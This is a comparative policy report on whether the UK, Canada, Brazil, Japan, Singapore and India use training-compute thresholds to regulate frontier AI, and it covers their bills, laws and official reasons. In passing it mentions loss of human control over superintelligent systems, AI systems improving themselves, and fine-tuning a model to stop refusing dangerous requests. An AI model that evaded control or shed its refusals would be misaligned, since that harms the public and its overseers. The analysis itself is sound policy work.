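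Ministers would have fairly wide discretion over the details. The regulations on compute would take effect unless Parliament voted against them, a weaker check than the advance approval the bill requires for adding new precursor skills. The bill sets no deadline for making the compute regulations. Removing a provider from the register would need Parliament's approval, but adding one would require only a notice with reasons, which seems the wrong way round.

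### Why the government declined to back it

*UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government told reporters the bill was not the "right approach" and that it was exploring narrower measures on national security. That makes the bill very unlikely to pass. Bills from individual MPs rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Sobel argued in his speech that nobody knows how to keep a superintelligent system under human control, and that building one in Britain would put a "rogue power" in the country's data centres.

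Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, gave fuller reasons at Labour's party conference, as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He said the UK had neither the energy nor the data centres to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there.

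Neither reason is convincing. The bill would apply if a substantial part of the technical or organisational work took place in the UK, so even with a shortage of British data centres, it could cover researchers in London who designed a model and trained it in Texas. On copyright, John Buyers of the law firm CMS told Breese that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer may train on material it owns or has licensed, and one that uses other people's work without permission usually risks a civil lawsuit rather than prosecution.

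The government has better grounds for hesitation in the bill's own text. The offences are very broad for crimes that carry a life sentence, and the monitoring rules let ministers set the most important figure. The published version also contains mistakes. For instance, the clause that sets fines for ignoring the prescribed precautions refers to the wrong subsection. Ministers could have adopted the bill's monitoring of large clusters without the rest, but they have not said whether the narrower measures they are exploring include such monitoring.

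### A wider bill, or international principles first

Six days after presenting his bill, Sobel called for a quite different one. On 14 September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which he chairs and whose members come from both Houses of Parliament, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), calling for a dedicated AI law. In the committee's accompanying statement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), Sobel said that the law should cover the whole supply chain and that a single regulator should enforce it.

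The harms in the report have little to do with model size. They include sexualised deepfakes, prisoner profiling that disproportionately affects ethnic minorities, software that flags workers for discipline without good cause, and facial recognition in public places. Developers can build most of these tools with a tiny fraction of 10^26 FLOP. A law aimed at them would have to define its scope by use, as South Korea does for high-impact AI, and would need a separate definition for frontier models if it also covered them. The committee still wanted developers to take more responsibility, because it found that they can currently pass liability on to the less powerful organisations that use their systems.

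The government replied on 20 November and stressed the role of existing specialist regulators, as Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported. Ten days later Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. When asked about a dedicated AI bill, he indicated that countries should first agree on common principles.

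He hopes to secure them in a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

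The announcement includes no compute figure and doesn't define which developers would have to do these things. The lack of a definition will matter most for incident reports and outside checks, which would be far too burdensome for a student project but which Illinois already requires of large developers. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and these could include a definition.

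A training-compute threshold would be a rather poor fit for Burnham's main worry, which is that AI systems may soon improve themselves with little or no human direction. In the transcript published by Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he quoted a letter in which the institute told him that companies were already using AI to build their next models. A threshold would treat two training runs of 10^26 FLOP the same even if people designed one and an AI system designed the other. The British text that comes closest to addressing this worry is the clause on automated AI research in Sobel's bill, which the government had turned down in September.

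The best argument for Burnham's order of events is that the UK has limited power over companies that do most of their work elsewhere, as the Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024. But agreement may be hard to reach. President Trump told the United Nations in September that he would resist attempts to rein in AI, hours before Burnham told the same meeting that the UK could be an "honest broker" on AI standards, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. Wingate (2026) reported that month, in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, that Britain had not signed a Finnish-led declaration on keeping AI under human control.

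A domestic law wouldn't have to wait for the compact. Caputo and colleagues saw national law as one way to shape international rules, and a British act could let developers comply by meeting an equivalent foreign or international standard, much as Illinois does with federal rules. Burnham accepted that governments might have to start putting safeguards in place before the G20 summit in November 2027. According to Business Quarter, the government has set no timetable for a bill.

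## Canada, Brazil and other countries: whether their AI bills copied the EU presumption

Canada and Brazil wrote comprehensive AI bills that borrowed from the EU, but neither bill presumed that a model was risky because of the amount of computation used to train it. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025. Brazil's Senate passed its bill in December 2024, and the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, was still discussing it in October 2026. The Brazilian bill uses the EU's category of "systemic risk" but sets no numerical threshold for it. The Canadian bill had no such category or threshold.

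### Canada's first definition was empty

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) was Part 3 of Bill C-27, which the Canadian government introduced in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. It proposed to regulate "high-impact" systems but left the criteria for them to regulations the government had not yet written. Elizabeth May, a Green Party MP, complained of tautology and asked when anyone would know what the bill meant, according to the debate record on openparliament.ca. *Canada's proposed AI law*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, called the bill an authorising framework that left most of the detail for later.

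Industry and civil society groups also found it too vague, according to The Logic's *Champagne seeks to bring generative tools, social media algorithms into proposed AI*. The bill had gone to a House of Commons committee in April 2023, and on 28 November the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, gave the committee the text of his amendments (Fasken's *Bill C-27* (2023)).

The amendments, which Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) published with a guide to its reasons, replaced the empty definition with a list of uses. A system would be high-impact if at least one of its intended uses fell into one of seven classes:

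- decisions about employment
- decisions about who receives a service, at what price and in what order
- biometric identification, or judging behaviour or state of mind from biometric data
- moderating or ranking content online
- health care and emergency services
- decisions by courts and administrative bodies
- policing

Deeth Williams Wall's *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (2023), which marks the changes on the original text, shows wording about intended uses replacing the old criteria. None of the seven classes depends on model size.

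### Canada's rules for general-purpose systems

The amendments also added general-purpose systems, a category the 2022 bill had lacked. These were systems designed for use in many fields and for many purposes, or designed to be adapted for such use. Before first releasing one commercially, a company would have had to assess the harm that any foreseeable use might cause, reduce the risks, test whether its measures worked, and build in features for human oversight. It would also have needed a plain-language description of the system and a third party's assessment of its compliance. If the system generated text, images, audio or video, the company would have had to make its best efforts to let the public recognise the output as AI-generated.

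These duties would have applied to every general-purpose system. The EU presumes systemic risk in a large model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP but not in a phone chatbot trained with 9 × 10^22, whereas Canada would have given both developers the same list of duties. The small developer could have written a simpler accountability framework, because the amendments tied that document to the size of the business and its risks, but it would still have needed the third-party assessment.

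The Canadian rule also differed from the EU's on modified models. A changed system counted as a new one if, for example, the change could create different risks or make the existing safeguards less effective. A company that fine-tuned a model to stop refusing dangerous requests might use less than a thousandth of the original training compute. That is far below the one-third at which the EU would treat the company as a provider, but in Canada it would probably have had to carry out the whole pre-release procedure. The Canadian rule seems better for that case, though it requires a judgement about risk, while the EU test requires only a calculation.

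Cabinet could probably have added a compute threshold later without returning to Parliament. The amendments let regulations prescribe further measures for general-purpose systems and distinguish between categories of systems, so cabinet could, for example, have required extra testing only for systems trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It seems cabinet could not have used a threshold to exempt small developers from the duties in the act itself. It also could not easily have added large models to the high-impact list, because that list consisted of uses of AI.

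The main weakness of the Canadian approach, compared with a compute threshold, was that its duties began late. They would have applied once a company offered a system commercially or used it in trade across provincial or national borders. According to the guide, companies would not have had to demonstrate compliance during research and development. A laboratory could therefore have trained the largest model in the world and studied it for a year before any duty applied, whereas in the EU a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends.

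### Canada did not reject a number

The guide does not discuss a compute threshold, so it isn't evidence that the government considered and rejected one. Its stated concerns about general-purpose systems are the number of people they reach, disinformation, and the unexpected uses people find for versatile tools.

Champagne sent his amendments on 28 November 2023, before EU negotiators reached political agreement on the AI Act, including its 10^25 presumption, on 8 December. Canada therefore couldn't have copied the final European rule, though it could have copied the American figure of 10^26, which was then four weeks old. However, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada listed several points on which it was following the EU, including the stage at which duties begin and the treatment of substantially modified systems.

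A compute threshold wouldn't have satisfied the bill's critics. Responding to the minister's earlier outline, Sookman (2023) objected in *Government proposals to amend AIDA* that the government still would not say how much risk to health and safety, or how much bias, made a system high-impact. A compute threshold can separate a large general-purpose model from a small one, but an employer can't use it to determine whether its recruitment software is risky enough to regulate.

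The amendments never became law because Bill C-27 lapsed when the government prorogued Parliament in January 2025 (KYE Protocol's *AIDA*). In a speech that June, Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister for AI, said the country would put less emphasis on regulation and more on the economic benefits of AI. He was speaking about regulation in general, and his remarks don't show his view of compute thresholds.

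### Brazil kept the category and left out the number

Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur for Brazil's Bill 2338/2023, revised the text and advised his committee on amendments. His *Complementação de Voto* set out the committee's version in early December 2024. The Senate approved a substitute text on 10 December and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, according to the Senate's official record. Senators could still change the committee's wording on the floor, so the text the Chamber received may differ slightly.

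The committee's text defines a general-purpose system as one based on a model trained on large-scale databases and able to perform a wide variety of tasks. The definition doesn't quantify "large-scale", which is the nearest it comes to a measure of training. The text defines systemic risk as the potential negative effects of a general-purpose and generative system that have a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights.

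The EU ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities, whereas the Brazilian definition depends only on effects. An old, fairly small model could pose a systemic risk in Brazil if millions of people relied on it for advice about welfare benefits and it often wrongly told them they didn't qualify. A much larger model with few users might not, unless its developer could foresee serious misuse.

The developer makes the first judgement, in these steps:

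1. It carries out a preliminary assessment of every general-purpose and generative system to identify the expected level of risk, including any systemic risk. It has to consider the uses that it can reasonably expect.
2. If it finds systemic risk, it must meet further requirements before releasing the system commercially. It documents its tests and the risks it could not remove, publishes a summary of the training data, follows standards for reducing energy use, and writes instructions that other companies can understand.
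3. If the system is generative, the developer must also identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, the integrity of information and free expression. This applies whether or not the developer found systemic risk.

The committee had made preliminary assessments good practice rather than an obligation for AI systems in general, but the article on general-purpose systems still requires the developer to do one. As with South Korea's risk condition, a careless developer may find little risk, and the Brazilian text has no presumption that would prompt an official to ask about the assessment.

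### An older European draft

Much of the second step seems to come from the negotiating position that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, which set duties for all "foundation models" and had no compute threshold. The Brazilian article follows that position closely, in places almost word for word. For example, both require the developer to document risks that remain after development, and both apply whether the model stands alone, forms part of a product or comes under a free and open-source licence.

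The EU added the category of systemic risk to its text later, together with the 10^25 presumption, in the agreement of December 2023. The Brazilian committee therefore appears to have combined the older list of duties with the newer category but omitted the presumption. When the committee did this, the EU's AI Act had been in force for four months, so unlike the Canadian government, it could have copied the presumption. The omission may have been deliberate, but Gomes did not discuss compute when he explained his final changes.

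The senators' recorded disagreements were about whether the duties on general-purpose and generative AI should apply only to systems classed as high-risk. Four amendments, from Mecias de Jesus, Izalci Lucas and Laércio Oliveira, would have made this change. Gomes rejected them, saying the text already limited these duties to systems with systemic risk. That is true of the documentation duties, but not of the preliminary assessment or the duties on generative AI. A small Brazilian start-up with a harmless image generator would still have to comply with both, though a compute threshold could have exempted it.

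### Which authority would decide, and when

Under the committee's text, the "competent authority" can simplify or waive the duties on general-purpose systems, depending on the risk and the state of the art. It would do so together with the other members of the SIA, a national system for AI regulation. According to Vilela, the ANPD, Brazil's data protection authority, coordinates the SIA in the Senate's bill. On 8 December 2025, the government sent Congress a separate bill to establish the SIA. IAB Nacional's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026), a paper from a Brazilian lawyers' institute, notes that the ANPD has since become a regulatory agency.

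The authority could use this power to excuse models below 10^25 FLOP from the documentation duties, which would create a kind of compute threshold. But the article does not let it declare that a larger model poses systemic risk when the developer has concluded otherwise. It might be able to do so through a general power to supervise and correct developers, but that is much less direct than the EU's power to designate a model.

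The Chamber may still change the Senate's text, including its definition of systemic risk. Its special committee on AI held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to the research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2025). In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote until the two houses could agree (Lins, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, 2026). The Chamber's rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro, was still drafting his report at the time (Correio do Povo, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana e condiciona a alinhamento*, 2026). On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as still under discussion, with 37 other proposals attached to it.

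### Three groups

| Text | Status | Compute number | Systemic-risk category | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, original AIDA (June 2022) | Lapsed January 2025 | None | No | Copied neither |
| Canada, government amendments (November 2023) | Never enacted | None | No | Copied neither |
| Brazil, Senate committee text (December 2024) | Senate passed the bill; pending in the Chamber in October 2026 | None in the definition of systemic risk or the rules on general-purpose AI | Yes | Copied the category without the number |

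None of the bills in this comparison copied the EU's number. South Korea's threshold doesn't copy it either, because it uses the American figure as one of several conditions that must all be met.

These cases show that a country can follow the EU's general approach without adopting its compute rule, but other countries may have adopted it. Vietnam passed an AI law in December 2025, and no one can say whether it copied the rule without checking its drafts and decrees.

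### Leaving the number to a regulator

These laws and bills differ in how much they leave to regulators. The EU's regulator can only amend a figure already in the act, while South Korea's parliament chose the measure and left the figure to a decree. In Brazil, the Senate committee's text lets the authority decide whether to use compute at all. The first Canadian draft left open even which kinds of system the law would cover.

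Delegation helps a legislature most when its own work is slow. Bill C-27 was before Parliament for just over two and a half years. The training compute of notable models was growing four- to fivefold a year in that period, or roughly 35 to 60 times over the life of the bill. A threshold set just above the largest model of June 2022 would have been far below the leading models by the time the bill lapsed, and MPs would have had to keep amending it while the bill was still before Parliament.

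Delegation also makes a bill harder to judge. May and the other critics of the first Canadian draft couldn't tell whom it would affect, and the government spent much of 2023 rewriting it in response. Delegation wasn't the only cause of the delay, since the bill also contained a large privacy reform. But when a bill doesn't indicate its scope, every company has reason to think it might be covered.

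Duties based on training compute fall on a few large laboratories, while duties based on use fall on employers, hospitals, banks and their suppliers. Elected politicians ought to choose between these measures, because the choice decides who pays to comply and whom the law protects. Moving a compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 is a more technical decision, although it can still release a large group of developers from their duties.

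Gomes faced the same problem with Brazil's list of high-risk uses. He wanted regulators to be able to add to the list, because a fixed one would become outdated and give an unfair advantage to companies whose risky products were not on it. He also thought regulators had too much discretion. The committee therefore required them to hear from the affected industries before adding a use, and strengthened their duty to give reasons. Regulators also have to provide a transition period. The article on waiving the duties for general-purpose AI has no such safeguards of its own.

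Canada's amendments set similar limits. Before changing the list of high-impact uses, cabinet would have had to consider the severity and extent of the harm, the circumstances of the people affected, and whether another law already covered the use adequately. Critics had also warned of a conflict of interest, because the minister who would enforce the act was also responsible for economic development. The amendments moved investigations to a commissioner, but kept the commissioner in the same department. A minister who sets a compute threshold would face the same conflict when a domestic laboratory asks for a higher one.

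Rules like these, especially the transition period, would suit a compute threshold well. Suppose a regulator lowers a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in May, when a developer is halfway through a 3 × 10^25 FLOP training run that it planned as exempt. Without a transition rule, the developer would have to produce risk assessments for decisions it made months earlier, or stop a run that may have cost tens of millions of dollars. If the new threshold applied only to runs that began after a set date, the regulator could still update the threshold, and developers would know which rule applied before paying for compute.

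## Japan, Singapore and India: regulating without a compute trigger

Japan, Singapore and India have no training-compute threshold and no law that puts special duties on developers of frontier models. Japan's 2025 AI law requires companies to cooperate with the government but contains no penalties. Singapore publishes voluntary frameworks and free testing software, and India relies mainly on existing laws. Of the three, Japan has said the most about compute and came closest to regulating large models.

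### The Japanese plan to designate large developers

In February 2024, four lawyers and a law professor proposed a law for the most powerful AI models. They were volunteers from a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), and their draft was a private proposal. Under the draft, which Tonomura, Okada and colleagues (2024) titled *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案*, the state would designate developers of foundation models "of a certain scale and purpose". The scheme had four steps:

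1. A designated developer sets up seven safety measures. These include testing by its own staff and outsiders in high-risk areas, sharing information about risks with the government, protecting unreleased model weights, and publishing what its AI can and can't do.
2. Companies or industry bodies write the detailed standards, because they can update them faster than the state can.
3. The developer reports regularly to the government or to a body such as Japan's AI Safety Institute. The government publishes its assessment and can demand corrections. It can also inspect the company after a breach or an incident.
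4. Developers that break their reporting duty or disobey an order face fines or criminal penalties. The draft left the amounts open.

The seven measures came from promises that large AI companies had made to the US government in 2023. The drafters left out an eighth promise, to develop AI that helps solve society's greatest problems.

They also left open how to measure scale. Their example indicators were the number of parameters, the training data and whether the model was general-purpose. They didn't list training compute, although parameters and data largely determine it. The choice matters because different indicators can rank models differently. Suppose one model has a trillion parameters, uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 10 trillion tokens. Another uses all of its 100 billion parameters for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens. The first has ten times as many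 parameters, but the second uses eight times as much training compute (2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, compared with 3 × 10^24).

The drafters hadn't decided whether the state should pick developers or wait for them to come forward, or whether to cover only models used in services offered in Japan. Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft of a "Basic Law for Promoting Responsible AI"* (2024) says the draft was not intended to include small models or start-ups.

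Their case for a law rested on two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the international agreements on AI offers a frontier model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about its training data or security. In the other, something goes wrong with an American or European model. The developer deals first with the regulators with legal power over it, and Japan gets less information and gets it later. The second scenario is the better argument, because it could happen even if every developer behaved responsibly.

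### Why the plan faded

In May 2024, the government's AI Strategy Team asked in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* whether Japan needed a law to supplement voluntary guidelines for developers of high-risk models, with large foundation models as the main example. The team thought the state should avoid regulating low-risk developers, many of whom were start-ups or researchers.

The team already doubted that it could define the first group by a number. It wrote that risk levels were hard to set quantitatively because a model's scale might not be proportional to its performance as technology advanced. It suggested considering scale together with use and other factors.

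Two expert panels, the AI Strategic Council and the AI Institutional Study Group, then studied the matter from July 2024. Their draft report, published in December, recorded the EU and American thresholds. The *Interim Report*, the government's provisional translation of that draft, notes that other countries regulate by training compute or number of users. It adds that, because developers had built powerful AI that did not depend on scale, "it is necessary to consider what factors should be taken into account". The final Japanese version of 4 February 2025 kept this point.

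This is the clearest official Japanese statement about compute, and it is fairly mild, questioning the measure and calling for further study. *New Government Policy Shows Japan Favors a Light Touch for AI Regulation*, an analysis by Hiroki Habuka for the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and says the report had rejected regulating only large foundation models. Habuka also says that both papers from early 2024 recommended new regulation for such models, which overstates what the May paper recommended.

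A broader decision against binding duties ended the plan. The doubt about scale can't explain this by itself, because the February draft had left the measure of scale open. The government could have kept designation and chosen another measure, such as test results.

Habuka offered three explanations for that decision in CSIS's *Unpacking Japan’s AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka* (2025): the risks of advanced models were hard to assess, the United States and Europe were moving away from strict regulation, and the LDP had lost its majority in the October 2024 election, which made ambitious laws harder to pass. He considered the 2024 proposals an exception to Japan's long preference for voluntary guidance and thought events abroad had probably influenced them. He helped design that policy at the economy ministry and now leads an association of nearly 100 companies working on AI governance, so he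 knows the subject well but isn't neutral.

The dates support only part of this account. President Trump revoked the American order only after the panels had published their draft, so the revocation can't have caused it, though his election in November 2024 may have influenced it. The doubt about scale predated both elections. The panels also knew about the designation plan. Minutes in AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024) list three of its five authors, Okada, Ikegai and Tonomura, as panel members.

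Masaaki Taira, who had led the LDP's AI team, was Digital Minister by then. Sakamaki (2025) reported in *Japan's light-touch regulatory plans back 'most AI-friendly nation' ambitions* that Taira supported making Japan the world's most AI-friendly nation.

### What the 2025 Act does instead

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and it was fully in effect by September. CSIS's *Japan’s Agile AI Governance in Action* describes it as meant to support AI rather than restrict it. Most of its duties fall on the government, which must promote research, share computing facilities, train specialists and write a national plan.

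Companies' main duty comes from Article 7 of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (Japanese Law Translation, 2025), under which anyone who develops AI products or uses AI in business "must cooperate" with government measures. The duty applies to a bakery that takes orders through a chatbot as well as to a frontier laboratory.

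The government's main powers come from two other articles. Under Article 13, it must write guidelines in line with international norms. Under Article 16, it must study AI developments, analyse cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and use the findings to give companies guidance, advice and information. According to Chambers' *AI Regulation in Japan*, the government may issue guidance to a company that violates its duties and publicly disclose relevant information. The guidelines date from 19 December 2025 and the national plan from 23 December. The guidelines also cover ordinary people, whom the Cabinet Office (2026) asks to use AI responsibly and with some understanding of it.

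Suppose a foreign laboratory offers a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in Japan, and someone uses it to break into a hospital's computers. Japanese officials can investigate, ask the laboratory for its safety tests, advise it to fix the problem and tell the public what they found. They can't fine the laboratory under the Act if it refuses to hand over the tests. The 2024 draft would also have given them a right to regular reports before any attack, but the Act does not.

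For a large company, bad publicity in Japan could easily cost more than South Korea's maximum fine of about $20,000, so the practical financial difference between the two countries' approaches is smaller than it looks. Korea's law does have the advantage of specifying what a covered developer must do before anything goes wrong.

### Singapore: guidance and testing tools

Singapore also relies on guidance, but it has done more to help companies test their AI. In May 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit it had set up, published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI*. The voluntary framework covers nine subjects, including accountability, data, incident reporting, security and outside testing. It encourages developers to disclose how they built and tested a model.

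The framework says that governments may need more information about advanced models with implications for national security or society, and that policymakers could define levels of risk above which extra oversight would apply. It doesn't set such a level or specify compute as the measure.

A second framework, from January 2026, deals with AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. It advises companies to limit an agent's tools and access from the start, decide when a person must approve an action, test and monitor the agent, and explain to users what it can do. All of this concerns how a company sets up an agent. An agent that can only read a calendar is much less dangerous than one that can transfer money, but if both run on the same model, they fall on the same side of a compute threshold.

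Singapore's testing tools work at a similar level. AI Verify, first released in 2022, combines technical tests with questions about a company's procedures. Project Moonshot, from 2024, runs standard sets of test questions on large language models and helps testers try to provoke unwanted responses. A bank could use it to check whether its customer chatbot reveals private information, however much compute was used to train the underlying model.

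Singapore's reasons for having no compute rule have to be inferred from its policy choices. Its spending suggests that it wants to attract AI business. Prabhakar and colleagues report that it has committed S$1 billion to AI over five years and another S$150 million to help businesses get computing power, and that its governance tools are non-binding. These policies are consistent with a wish not to discourage companies, but they don't show that Singapore ever considered and rejected a threshold.

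### India: existing law first

India explained its choice more directly, though its explanation concerns AI laws in general. In January 2025 a government subcommittee published a draft report on AI governance for public comment. The report examined how existing laws applied to problems such as deepfakes, cyberattacks, copyright and discrimination. It mainly recommended better coordination between ministries, a database of AI incidents and voluntary transparency commitments from companies.

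The *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which the IT ministry released in November 2025, similarly concluded that India did not need a separate AI law on the current assessment of risks, because existing laws could deal with many of the harms. For example, someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can be prosecuted under the Information Technology Act or the criminal code, and the data protection law governs the use of personal data to train models. Where the laws have gaps, the guidelines favour targeted amendments.

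One of the seven principles in India's guidelines is "innovation over restraint". The guidelines call for a new group of officials to coordinate policy, with advice from experts and the country's AI Safety Institute. They also propose that liability depend on a company's role, the level of risk and whether it took proper care, and a compute threshold doesn't help to divide responsibility this way. For example, a hospital that ignored a known fault in its diagnostic software could bear more responsibility than the firm that supplied the model.

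### Who gave which reason

Only one of the usual reasons for declining to set a compute threshold comes from a government statement about compute. Others come from statements about binding AI rules in general or are inferred from what a country has done.

| Reason | Where it comes from | What it tells against |
|---|---|---|
| A model's size no longer shows how capable it is | Japan, stated about compute | Compute thresholds in particular |
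| Duties should follow use and harm | Japan and India, stated about AI rules in general; Singapore, inferred | Any law aimed mainly at model developers |
| Binding rules could hold back investment and new products | Japan and India, stated about AI rules in general; Singapore, inferred | Any binding law, but a narrow one less |
| Few domestic developers would be covered | Inferred | Neither, if the law also covers foreign developers |
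| Voluntary action and testing should come first | Japan and India, stated about AI rules in general; Singapore, inferred | Any binding law |
| Rules should match international norms | Japan, stated about AI rules in general; Singapore, inferred | Neither by itself |
| Politics at home and abroad had changed | Japan, inferred by Habuka | Any binding law at that moment |

China's reasons, which mostly concern content and public order, are also inferred.

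### Numbers that go out of date

Japan's doubt about scale is well founded. A training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered DeepSeek-V3, and Habuka notes that Japanese companies quickly began adapting DeepSeek's models for their customers.

But this example shows only that a threshold can miss capable models, not that models above it are harmless or that a government gains nothing by asking their developers for safety tests. Under the 2024 draft, Japan could have added both South Korea's technology condition and the EU's power to designate smaller models.

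The panels also wanted any binding rule to draw a clear line between what it regulates and what it permits. A compute threshold does this better than most measures. Judging models by "scale and use, considered together" might identify dangerous ones more accurately, but a company would find it harder to know in advance whether it was covered.

The panels also wrote that regulation should not force or favour particular kinds of technology. This principle gives Japan a stronger argument against a compute threshold than the one the panels made, because a threshold favours techniques that need less training compute, such as distillation or running a finished model for longer on each question. The panels did not apply the principle to compute.

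### Use, harm and the gap in existing law

The case for regulating by use is strongest for ordinary harms. A biased hiring tool can hurt applicants whatever its size, and labour regulators know more about hiring than an AI agency would. Japan's final report listed the main risks from AI, with an example of each and the laws that apply. It listed at least one existing law each for forgery, fraud, discrimination, faulty self-driving cars and computer viruses, but none for the risk that people lose control of an artificial general intelligence, a system as able as a person at most tasks.

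Japanese police have already dealt with a case of someone using generative AI to make a computer virus, and the criminal code covered it. But the code punishes the person who made the virus, after the fact. It doesn't require the model's developer to find out beforehand whether the model can write one. India's laws on impersonation and personal data have the same limit.

Laws that regulate AI by how it is used are a good reason to leave hiring software and medical devices out of a compute rule, but a weaker reason to have no rule for developers at all. South Korea has both use-based rules and rules for developers.

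### Investment and small firms

Japan is worried about its low investment in AI. The Cabinet Office's outline of the AI bill put private AI investment in 2023 at about $700 million in Japan, twelfth in the world, against $67.2 billion in the United States. Only 9% of people in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* interprets the Act as an attempt to raise investment and use by giving companies a predictable and friendly legal environment. The official summary in Japanese Law Translation's *Outline of the Act on Promotion* says Japan aims to be the friendliest country for developing and using AI.

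The panels also argued that Japanese companies take compliance seriously, so a new rule might make them hesitate more than necessary over research or new services. They wanted any general rule to be manageable for companies of every size, including start-ups.

Supporters of thresholds reply that a high threshold exempts small firms, and the figures support this. A start-up that trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens uses 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of 10^26. Reaching 10^26 at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $139 million, or a fifth of all private AI investment in Japan in 2023. A company that can spend this much on one training run can afford to write a safety report. A clear threshold might also reassure cautious companies, since nearly all of them could see at once that the rule didn't apply to them.

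The reply has limits. Training keeps getting cheaper, so a fixed compute threshold will cover more companies over time unless the government raises it. A foreign developer might also delay releasing a model in a smaller market to avoid extra paperwork, which would hurt Japanese businesses that wanted to build on it. That is a real drawback for a country trying to increase its use of AI, though it depends more on how heavy the duties are than on how the law measures size.

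The same document also gives a reason for more regulation. It cites surveys in which 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulating and only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use. If unease keeps people from using AI, well-chosen rules could increase its use, as the AI Strategy Team had acknowledged in May 2024. The surveys don't show whether a rule for a few large laboratories would reassure people.

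### A rule with few domestic targets

A government might see little point in a compute threshold that no local company would reach. In a September 2025 talk marked as containing personal views, Shoji Watanabe said that Japan was struggling to compete on the scale of general-purpose models and that small, efficient models trained on local languages and culture were more promising.

ABCI 3.0, a Japanese public supercomputer that opened in January 2025, has 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips and a peak speed of 6.22 × 10^18 FLOP/s, according to Prabhakar and colleagues. A developer using the whole machine at 40% of peak speed would need about 465 days to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 47 days to reach 10^25, so a Japanese project could reach a threshold set at the EU's level. Private clusters in Japan may be faster.

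The panels noted that foreign companies supply much of the generative AI used in Japan, and they wanted any AI law to cover those companies so that Japanese firms wouldn't be at a disadvantage. They didn't use the lack of domestic targets as an argument against regulation. By that reasoning, a rule that covers mainly foreign developers serves its purpose and places very little burden on domestic industry.

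Enforcement is the harder problem. A country with no frontier laboratories has less influence over them, and American trade groups may object, as CCIA did in South Korea. Japan's large market gives it some leverage. Singapore's market is much smaller, so it may achieve more by offering useful tests than by threatening fines, though this is an inference from its size and not a reason Singapore has given.

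### Voluntary testing and international norms

Singapore's investment in test software is sensible, but the software doesn't determine who has to use it. A rule with a compute threshold could require every developer above the threshold to run certain tests and share the results. Having good tests is therefore not an argument against a threshold.

The disagreement is about whether developers will test their models and share the results without being required to. The Japanese panels wanted to limit legal regulation to cases where voluntary efforts couldn't be expected to work. Large laboratories do test their models and publish many of the results, which supports that approach. The best argument against it is the 2024 draft's scenario of a crisis abroad. A company may cooperate with everyone in normal times, but in an emergency it will respond first to the governments that can punish it.

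International consistency is a weaker reason for waiting than it was. When the panels finished their report, the US federal government had just dropped its threshold, and Japan preferred to build on the G7's voluntary code for advanced AI, which it had helped to create. Japan, like the UK, could now copy the 10^26 figure that South Korea and three American states share, but it would still have to decide which duties to attach to it.

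### After the security incidents of 2026

None of the three governments appears to have adopted a compute threshold in response to the AI security incidents of 2026. The comparison by Prabhakar and colleagues, current to 15 August, still describes a Japanese law without penalties for companies, nonbinding tools in Singapore and an "evolving" governance structure in India. Many of the year's incidents came to light after that date, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the governments have reacted.

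Of the three countries, Japan has the clearest legal opening for adding a compute trigger. The AI Promotion Act requires the government to review the law in light of international trends and social and economic changes, and to act on the results if necessary, though it sets no deadline. Ministers could use guidelines to ask developers that exceed a certain amount of training compute for more information, and Article 7 would oblige those developers to cooperate. Fines and the compulsory reports proposed in the 2024 draft would need a new law.

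## International codes and conventions: how they define advanced AI

None of the main international agreements on AI contains a compute threshold. Some describe the systems they cover by capability, in phrases such as "the most advanced AI systems", and others apply to AI of any size. The only binding treaty among them, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, had not entered into force by late October 2026.

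| Text | Status | What decides whether a developer is covered | Compute number |
|---|---|---|---|
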